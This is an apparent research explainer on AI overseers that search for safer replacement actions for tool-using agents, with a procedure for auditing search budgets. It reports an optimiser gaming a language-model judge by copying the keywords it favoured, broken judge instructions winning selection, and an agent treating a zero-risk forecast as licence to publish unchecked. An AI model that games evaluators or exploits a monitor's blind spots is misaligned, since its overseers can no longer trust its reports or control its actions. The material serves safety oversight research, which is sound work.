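| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 | −3.5 | +6.6 |

In the office tasks, all four agents followed the rules better under the constraint, but three completed less of their work. In the household tasks, only Gemini had more confirmed safe successes under the constraint. GPT-5.6-Terra's rule adherence in the office rose from 72.5 to 78.3, while its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In the household, its share of failed actions rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. Failed actions are those the environment couldn't carry out, for instance because an earlier step was missing,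 so they aren't necessarily unsafe.

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without predictions in the office setting three times, once as the baseline for each of three world models, and got adherence scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 is only slightly larger than that spread. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra used no predictions when they were optional, yet its confirmed safe successes fell from 27.5% to 22%. The content of the predictions can't have caused that drop, so the 1.5-point fall under the constraint may also be chance.

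Gemini's large household gain is doubtful for another reason. The published percentages match 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without predictions and 31 in 94 with the constraint. If those are the counts, the number of safe successes hardly changed, and the apparent gain depends on what happened in the unscored runs.

The constraint also increased the use of tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Average use per office task rose from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. In the household tasks, use rose by a factor of 3.2. These totals include the world model's calls, repeated copies of the history, and the agent's replanning, so they don't measure the number of candidates considered.

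Predictions were less effective when offered as advice. In the office tasks, agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs and then changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of correction from an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%. Some agents also took a low predicted risk as permission to proceed. In one recorded run, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish and didn't check further.

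### Predictions that reach further ahead

An overseer could use more search power to look further ahead. Zhao and colleagues tested seven world models on recorded runs, asking whether the current action or a later one would be risky. The tests covered up to six actions in the office setting, counting the current one, and up to three in the household setting.

Several models missed many more risky actions when they had to look beyond the current action. To judge the sixth action, a world model has to account for five earlier actions and results it hasn't seen. Overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions were harmless. If one action in ten is risky, a model that never warns is still right 90% of the time.

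One exception to the decline was a model built to simulate agents' environments, which kept a fairly stable detection rate when it judged the later action directly, without predicting each step in between. Even so, a deeper lookahead may not give the overseer better information. If the overseer also compares candidates by their long-range forecasts, it will favour those whose later risks the world model misses.

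### Safety gains from corrupted predictions

Zhao and colleagues then altered the feedback to test whether agents used its content. With Qwen in the office tasks, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text about folders and documents. Compared with normal feedback, rule adherence was 3.5 points higher and task completion was 10.5 points lower.

The overseer no longer gave an explanation, a risk score or a suggested fix, but its verdicts still blocked the same kinds of action. Blocking alone was enough to preserve the safety gain. A relevant explanation seems to have helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task.

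Another test reversed the overseer's verdicts, so that it let through actions it predicted to be risky and blocked those it predicted to be safe. Adherence rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a developer who looked only at adherence would prefer the reversed overseer to one that works properly.

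Giving the overseer better evidence about each action didn't solve the problem either. When it ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and judged the actual result, adherence was 84.7 and task completion 78.3, both slightly lower than with ordinary predictions. Checking the effect of one action doesn't prevent a violation several steps later.

### A predictive guard that does not search

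DreamGuard (Lin and colleagues, August 2026) provides more favourable evidence on prediction. It uses a small neural network to keep a running summary of the agent's actions and predict the situation after the next one. From this it estimates the immediate danger and the danger building up over the run. It then passes, holds or blocks the action, and its algorithm stops at the first hold or block. It considers one action per step and does not search for a replacement.

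On held-out runs from the benchmark used to train it, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and 10% to 29% of safe ones. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, its safety rate was 72.9% and task utility was 90.4%, the best balance among the guards tested.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose constrained setting follows the design of an earlier guard called SafePred. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SafePred caught only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs and took at least seven seconds per check, while DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds. DreamGuard also learned from examples labelled as hazardous, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly used general-purpose language models. A better predictor may therefore explain part of the difference in results.

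The two studies also measure different things. DreamGuard's results show how well a guard can detect danger when it judges one proposal at a time, but not what would happen if an overseer generated many candidates and ran the one with DreamGuard's lowest risk score. Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds to limit false alarms on safe runs, which doesn't limit how often an unsafe candidate would get the lowest score. They list revising unsafe actions as a possible extension.

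### When a language-model judge has the last word

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 field report, covers a stronger kind of search, in which an optimiser rewrote the instructions given to language models and evaluation scores determined which version to keep. The report shows how a search can exploit errors in an evaluation, but it does not test an overseer, because the optimiser changed instructions instead of choosing actions.

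An optimiser raised a judge's acceptance rate for an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the keywords the judge favoured, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

Another failure came from the software around a judge. The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable. The software then gave every item a score of 3 out of 5. These scores happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's original scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken instructions. An overseer would have a similar weakness if it treated an unreadable verdict as a pass.

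The system later allowed three attempts to revise a rejected change, and the optimiser kept the judge's earlier objections in memory. A change accepted on the third attempt may therefore satisfy the judge without being any better, as with an agent that learns from rejections. In about fifty rounds of optimisation, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, but they lowered measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

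The proposed remedy is to let fixed rules overrule the judge's approval. On the disk-cleaning server, such a rule might forbid any command that removes the last copy of a backup, however highly the judge scores it. The evidence comes from one family of models, mostly from small test sets and single runs, and it doesn't show how the failure rate changes from one attempt to the next.

### What the experiments leave constant

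To choose a search budget, a developer would need to run the same overseer on the same agent with several budgets and measure the harm the chosen actions actually do. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for a language-model agent that uses tools. Four studies come close, but each omits part of this test.

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose N actions at each step and another choose which to run. On long tasks in a computer terminal, success rates rose by 5% to 10% with four or eight candidates, while two candidates gave about the same results as one. The selecting models were stronger than the proposing ones, as an overseer might also be. But the researchers measured task success, not safety, and asked the selector for the action most likely to make progress. The unsafe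 shortcuts in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's tasks would often look attractive by that standard.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied how true safety changes as the number of sampled outputs, N, grows. Its system, which seems a natural design for an overseer, draws N outputs, removes those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest usefulness score. The filter accepts some unsafe outputs by mistake, and these may get higher usefulness scores than the safe ones.

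Unsafe outputs that pass the filter and score higher than any safe output act like the traps in the disk example. If they make up 1% of all draws, the system returns an unsafe output 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both learned models have very small average errors. In their experiments with language models, a wider search made it more likely that an unsafe output would pass the filter and outrank every safe one.

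They also show that limiting how far selection departs from the filtered distribution caps this risk at a level that doesn't rise with N. Let C be the average squared density ratio over the filtered outputs. If 1% of the filtered outputs are unsafe and C is at most 2, selection returns an unsafe one at most 11% of the time. The limit can't remove the original 1%, and in some cases the restrained method is no safer than best-of-N. The experiments used single outputs from a model, not an agent whose actions change what it can do next.

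*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) also tested revision limits directly, though only on text, by replaying the same revision loops with every limit from zero to eight. In a follow-up on 144 texts that still failed after eight revisions, only 12 succeeded within 32 revisions, 113 kept failing, and 19 ran out of room in the model's context window. These results show how quickly extra attempts can stop helping. Because the feedback was exact, they don't show how often extra attempts would fool an imperfect critic.

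*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) measures how harmful outcomes in agents vary with the number of calls to a verifier. These calls check whether an action is safe, but they don't widen a search for replacement actions.

The next table compares what each study allowed and varied.

| Study | Search allowed | What the researchers varied | Safety of an agent's actions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
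| Sun and colleagues | Three checks per step | Critic, loop and agent | Yes |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Three proposals per step | Overseer present or absent | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Revisions up to a configured limit | Control given to predictions, and their content | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | One proposal per step | Type of guard | Yes |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Up to eight candidates per step | Number of candidates, and models | No |
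| Wachi and colleagues | N outputs | Number of outputs | No, single outputs only |

The records of these experiments may already contain part of the missing evidence. Lowering K would not change a TRIAD run until the new limit ended it, so Sun and colleagues could replay their recorded runs with one or two checks per step and count the successful attacks and completed tasks. Testing larger limits would require new runs, which would have to include harder cases to be informative because only 2.5% of updates reached the present limit.

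## Setting a search budget and testing it

No published study has measured how harm changes with the budget in a tool-using agent, so developers have to measure this on their own overseers. The procedure below uses the disk-cleaning server and best-of-N, but it works as well for retries or any other limit a developer can raise in stages.

### Fix the fallback and the cost of the worst error

Both should be settled before anyone looks at test results, because they determine how much risk is acceptable. Let G be how much better a safe replacement is than the fallback, and L how much worse a harmful one is. If a search ends in a harmful replacement with probability *p*, it beats the fallback when (1 − *p*)G is more than *p*L, or

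*p* < G / (G + L)

Suppose a safe replacement is worth 0.9, leaving the disk alone and alerting an engineer is worth 0.5, and a trap is worth −10. Then G is 0.4, L is 10.5, and *p* must be below 3.7%. If the trap destroyed the company's only backups and was worth −1,000, the limit would be 0.04%. One in 1,000 of the agent's commands is a trap, so running even one candidate would exceed that limit, and the overseer should always use the fallback.

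The fallback also needs to be tested from the states in which it would run. If a full disk will soon stop the database, doing nothing is worth less than 0.5.

### Build a test set from rejected proposals

The test cases should be proposals that the critic rejected in real use, each with a snapshot of the server at the time. The overseer searches only after a rejection, so testing it on everyday commands would make it look safer than it is. The set should include wrongly rejected proposals, because the overseer searches after those too.

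Three hundred rejections from three long sessions provide far less evidence than 300 from separate tasks, because one misunderstanding can produce dozens of similar proposals. *When to Forget* (2026), which tests ways of trimming an agent's working context, deals with this by counting failures per task instead of per step. The developer should also keep the test cases out of the critic's training data and prompts.

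### Run rising budgets and judge the choices separately

For each rejected proposal, the developer draws one set of 100 candidate commands and records which one the critic would choose from the first 1, 4, 13, 36 and 100. This tests every budget on the same situations. The critic often chooses the same command at neighbouring budgets, so that command needs only one review.

A separate check that the search never uses then judges each choice. A second prompt to the critic's own model is a poor check because it may miss the same traps. Running the command in an isolated copy of the server is better, provided the copy runs long enough for delayed harm to appear. For example, moving the backups to the scratch disk looks harmless until the nightly wipe deletes them. Human reviewers need short batches because people quickly start approving out of habit, and including a few known traps among the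 cases will show how many they miss.

If the developer keeps rewriting the critic's prompt until the audit passes, the audit becomes part of the search and is no longer an independent check. To avoid this, the developer can save some cases for a single final test, or use a statistical method that accounts for prompts written in response to earlier test results, such as the one in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026).

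### Audit the chosen replacements

Auditing the critic on the commands that the search chooses is much quicker than auditing it on a random sample of candidates. In the disk example, where one candidate in 1,000 is a trap, a random audit would take about 3,000 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trap.

| Candidates per search | Choices that are traps | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one |
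|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random candidate) | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 749 |
| 13 | 1.3% | 231 |
| 36 | 3.5% | 84 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 30 |

In every row the critic scores about 3,000 candidates in total. The wider searches need fewer reviews because the critic itself selects the traps. A random audit would also give the wrong answer to the developer's question, since a critic that is right about 999 candidates in 1,000 can still choose a trap in one search out of 28.

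The last row suggests that a developer can easily discover what kinds of trap exist by testing the overseer at a much larger budget than it will ever have. The failure rate at that budget doesn't carry over to smaller ones, though, so the developer still has to audit choices made at the budget they intend to use.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the reviewers find no harmful choices among *n*. If each choice had probability *p* of being harmful, a clean audit would happen with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* · log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

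*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*, the same 95% limit that applied to types of command with clean records. After 300 clean reviews, the limit is 1%. The numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. With no failures, it falls to 2.3 at 90% confidence. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the exact version of the formula, which at 90% confidence requires 45 clean cases for a limit of 5% and 22 for a limit of 10%. At 95% confidence, the formula requires 59 and 29.

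The rule assumes that reviewers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a finding of no events depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of harmful choices, the limit becomes 3/(*n* · *s*). Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% in their coding sessions. At that rate, 300 clean reviews would support a limit of about 7% instead of 1%.

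### Stop before score and quality part

The developer can now plot the critic's average score and the separately judged quality against the budget, and look for the budget at which quality stops rising with the score. In the disk example, this happens at 36 candidates.

The turning point is hard to locate when failures are rare and severe. With traps worth −10 and 100 test cases, the average quality at N = 36 has a standard error of about 0.2, mostly because the number of traps that turn up varies by chance. That is much larger than the true difference of 0.03 between searching 36 candidates and not searching. A limit on the rate of harmful choices is therefore a better stopping rule than the peak of the curve.

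Testing several budgets raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The usual correction is to divide the permitted error, here 5%, among the tests. For five budgets and a harm limit of 2%, this raises the number of clean reviews needed at each budget from 149 to 228. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2021) describes a method that needs fewer reviews, called *fixed sequence testing*. The developer lists the budgets in advance, tests them in order starting with the one most likely to be safe, and stops at the first that fails. Each test can use the full 5% error because approving any unsafe budget requires passing the first unsafe one on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer can then pick the approved budget with the best measured quality. If none passes, the overseer uses the fallback.

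In the disk example, a developer could set the limit at 2%, below 3.7% to leave a margin, and run 149 reviews per budget with no traps allowed. N = 36 is unsafe by this standard and would pass less than 0.5% of the time. N = 13 is safe, with a trap rate of 1.3%, but would pass only 14% of the time. A small audit therefore tends to produce a budget lower than necessary. With 1,000 reviews, the developer could allow up to 12 traps and would approve N = 13 about half the time.

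The guarantee holds only if future rejections resemble the test cases. It applies to the particular test set the developer collected, and has a 5% chance of being wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with a weaker guarantee that holds on average over all the test sets the developer might have collected. The weaker guarantee usually needs less data, but the stronger one is preferable when a single violation would be serious.

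### Set a lower limit for irreversible actions

An overall audit can hide how little evidence there is about the worst cases. If only 40 of 300 clean reviews concerned irreversible commands, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/40, or 7.5%, for those commands. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the same rule to subgroups of patients.

When harm is irreversible, the chance that it ever happens matters more than the rate per search. An overseer that searches 600 times a year, with a 2% chance of irreversible harm each time, will almost certainly cause some within the year. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the rate per search has to be under about 0.009%. Showing this would take about 35,000 reviewed searches with no such harm, which few developers can manage. It is more practical to exclude irreversible commands from the search and have the overseer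 ask a person when no other kind of command would help.

A fixed rule should determine which commands count as irreversible, because a critic that misses the nightly wipe will also classify moving the backups as easy to undo. The move can be undone only until the wipe runs at midnight.

### Compare the critic with no critic

A rising curve doesn't prove that the critic is useful, since the developer may be comparing one bad budget with another. In November 2026, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, proposed an audit with proper controls. They studied language-model critics that guide the tuning of prediction models. For each dataset, they trained and scored 96 versions of a model in advance. A search could then try eight versions, and it returned the one with the best score on validation data. They compared four arms:

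- **No critic.** The search tries versions at random.
- **A second random search.** It differs from the first only in its random draws, so any gap between the two is luck.
- **The real critic.** A language model reads the results so far and names the next version to try.
- **An ideal critic.** It always picks the untried version with the highest validation score, which the real critic can't see.

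The measure of quality was AUC, the chance that a prediction model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The search did worse with an eight-billion-parameter critic than with no critic on seven of eight datasets. In the worst case, AUC fell by 0.245, from 0.93 to 0.68. Even an ideal critic would have raised AUC by less than 0.01 on any dataset.

Stronger critics mostly did less harm. The next table shows the change in AUC, relative to using no critic, on the worst and best of six datasets.

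| Critic | Worst dataset | Best dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (four datasets only) | −0.210 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.245 | +0.006 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.012 | +0.001 |
| Ministral 14B | −0.012 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.001 | +0.006 |

The 70-billion-parameter critic had a worse low point than one with eight billion, so size alone was not a reliable guide. Du and colleagues chose these datasets partly because the Llama 8B critic had done badly on them, so the table can't show how common the problem is.

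To find out which errors reduced performance, they took a good search policy and corrupted some of its choices. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by less than 0.005. On most datasets, replacing choices with deliberately bad ones lowered AUC by more than 0.01 once the share of bad choices reached between 60% and 90%. Random choices still explore, whereas errors that always point the same way keep the search away from the good versions. On the worst dataset, the real critic found a strong model in the first round, praised it in every later round, and kept proposing worse ones.

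In a simplified model of this trade-off, the critic gives good advice with probability *q* in each round, gives misleading advice with probability β, and otherwise chooses at random. Good advice is worth *m* random tries, and misleading advice is worth none. A round is then worth 1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − β random tries on average, so the critic can beat a random search only if *q*(*m* − 1) is greater than β. Du and colleagues show that meeting this condition isn't always enough.

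### What carries over to overseeing actions

The size of these losses doesn't carry over to an overseer, and neither does the tolerance for random errors. When Du and colleagues tuned prediction models, they measured every version before the search made its final choice, so a bad suggestion wasted one of eight tries. An overseer can't try a command on the live server first, so if the critic overrates a harmful command, the command runs.

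More search may also have opposite effects in the two settings. When Du and colleagues used 250 versions and 20 rounds, the loss on the worst dataset disappeared, though they changed both numbers together and can't tell which mattered. The longer search had more chances to find and keep a good version, but extending the search for a replacement command creates more chances to find a trap and run it.

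The controls do carry over. For an overseer, "no critic" means running the first candidate drawn, and the ideal critic is the separate check choosing from the same list. The fallback makes a useful fifth arm. In the disk example with traps worth −10, the expected values are:

| Arm | 13 candidates | 36 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate, no critic | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Critic's choice | 0.76 | 0.60 |
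| Ideal choice from the same list | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The gap between the last two rows at 36 candidates comes from the critic, so the developer should improve the critic or search less. A longer list would help even an ideal critic very little.

### Repeat the test when something changes

A result for one agent may not hold for another. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The critic ranked runs by risk of failure very well (AUC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again, up to three times per task. On one set of questions, this cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%.

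They recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the critic. Let *r* be the share of failing runs that the critic rescues and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervening helps if the agent's failure rate without the critic is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best form of intervention raised success by 2.8 points.

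The published rates fit 9 spoiled runs out of 16 successful ones, so the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. A pilot this small can reveal a disaster like the one with MiniMax, but it can't rule out rare harm. Because the pilot measures task success, a developer would have to count harmful actions separately.

Du and colleagues likewise advise recalibrating when the critic, the options or the data change. If the critic changes, the developer can rescore the stored candidates and review only the choices that differ, then add any proposals that the old critic accepted and the new one rejects. A new agent or tool requires more work because it changes which commands the agent proposes.

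### Adjusting caution while the agent works

Instead of relying on a fixed setting between tests, an overseer can adjust its caution after each result. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method for this called Calibrated Collective Oversight, published in May 2026. It starts from a *baseline action*, which plays the part of the fallback. Several critics score each candidate *a* and the baseline *a*₀, and the candidate's penalty is the total difference:

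Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

The overseer runs the action with the highest U(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), where U is the agent's own estimate of usefulness and λ sets the caution. A larger λ pulls the choice towards the baseline. After each action, the overseer observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates

λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

where α is the target loss rate and η is the step size. This rule comes from *conformal decision theory*, which keeps an average loss near a target without assuming anything about which situations will arise.

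Suppose the server faces the same choice at every step, with η = 0.1 and α = 10%. Compressing logs has a usefulness of 0.5 and a penalty of 1. Moving the backups has a usefulness of 0.95, a penalty of 3 and a loss of 1. Leaving the disk alone has zero usefulness, penalty and loss. Each harmless step lowers λ by 0.01, and each harmful one raises it by 0.09.

| Step | λ | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
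| 1 | 0 | Move the backups | 1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | Move the backups | 1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | Move the backups | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.27 falling to 0.23 | Compress logs | 0 |
| 9 | 0.22 | Move the backups | 1 |
| 10 to 18 | 0.31 falling to 0.23 | Compress logs | 0 |
| 19 | 0.22 | Move the backups | 1 |

From then on, the overseer does harm at every tenth step, which is the target rate. Because of the bad start, it does harm 13 times over 100 steps instead of 10.

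Adding up the updates shows why the average stays under control. After T steps, the average loss equals α + (λ_now − λ_start)/(ηT). Once λ reaches the level λ_safe at which the baseline always wins, there are no more losses, so λ can exceed that level by at most one step of size η. The average loss is therefore at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / T

Here λ_safe is 0.5, which gives a limit of 16% after 100 steps. Starting at 0.5 instead of zero would delay the first harmful action until step 29 and reduce the total to eight.

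Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices such as stealing or betrayal. They ran each setting ten times, with 100 steps per run.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
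| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violation rates came close to the targets, with a small overshoot at the 5% target that is consistent with a short run. In a separate coding test, the rate of harmful choices also stayed near a 5% target when the share of tasks containing a sabotaged candidate jumped from 20% to 80% and back. The rates in the three periods were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%.

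### When online adjustment is safe to use

The guarantee requires a baseline that never does harm. The games met this condition by construction, because a language model counted the violations in each option, the baseline was the option with the fewest, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. On a server where a full disk stops the database, a baseline of leaving the disk alone causes losses. Each loss would raise λ and make the overseer favor the same harmful baseline more strongly. The penalty also ignores direction, so it counts against even a command that every critic rates as safer than the baseline.

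Someone also has to observe the losses. If the overseer learns of only half of them, a 10% target permits a true rate of 20%. A reporting delay of up to D steps adds D/T to the limit. If nobody notices missing backups for 1,000 steps, the guarantee provides no protection for at least that long. Random reporting errors that average to zero do much less damage, since their effect fades as the run gets longer.

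The most serious objection is that the target limits only the average rate of harm. A target of 1% allows ten harmful actions in 1,000 steps, and if one of them destroys the only backups, later caution cannot undo the loss. In the worked example, the overseer relaxes after every harmless step until it does harm again. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

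This update suits mistakes that are frequent, minor and quickly visible, such as emptying a cache that an engineer has to rebuild. It could also adjust the number of candidates, with the fallback as the most cautious setting. In either case, the developer should restrict adjustments to the limit that the offline audit approved and exclude irreversible commands.

### Signs that the budget is wrong

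Between audits, the scores of the chosen replacements can show early that a budget is too high. In the disk example, every good command scores 1 and every trap scores 1.2. A choice that scores above anything reviewers have confirmed as good deserves a review before it runs. It is also a bad sign if engineers undo more replacements after a budget increase while the critic's average score rises.

Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the margin between the two highest scores. In one subject where a wider beam search had lowered accuracy, 44% of 2,770 selections had a margin below 0.1, so the scorer was barely distinguishing between the options. They also suggest a pilot comparing a width of two with a width of one. Both tests detect a noisy critic, but they would miss the traps in the disk example. A trap there outscores the next option by a clear margin of 0.2, and searching over two candidates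 is better than not searching, even with traps worth −10.

A budget is probably too low if the overseer often falls back even though the separate check finds a safe command slightly further down the list, and the next budget up still meets the harm limit. Lost work is another sign. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a guard that blocked suspect tool calls with only a generic warning raised the share of correct details in an agent's calls from 52.5% to 62.3%. But the share of needed details that the agent supplied fell from 26.6% to 21.3%, and the guard wrongly blocked 9.4% of calls. Specific feedback recovered most of the loss, so a clearer explanation may be a better first remedy than more attempts.

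A budget that keeps running out may still be large enough. In the question-answering runs that Vasudev and colleagues examined, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After one mistaken rejection, the agent often abandoned that answer and switched strategy, which triggered more interventions until the budget ran out. Before raising the limit, a developer should check whether the first rejection was correct.
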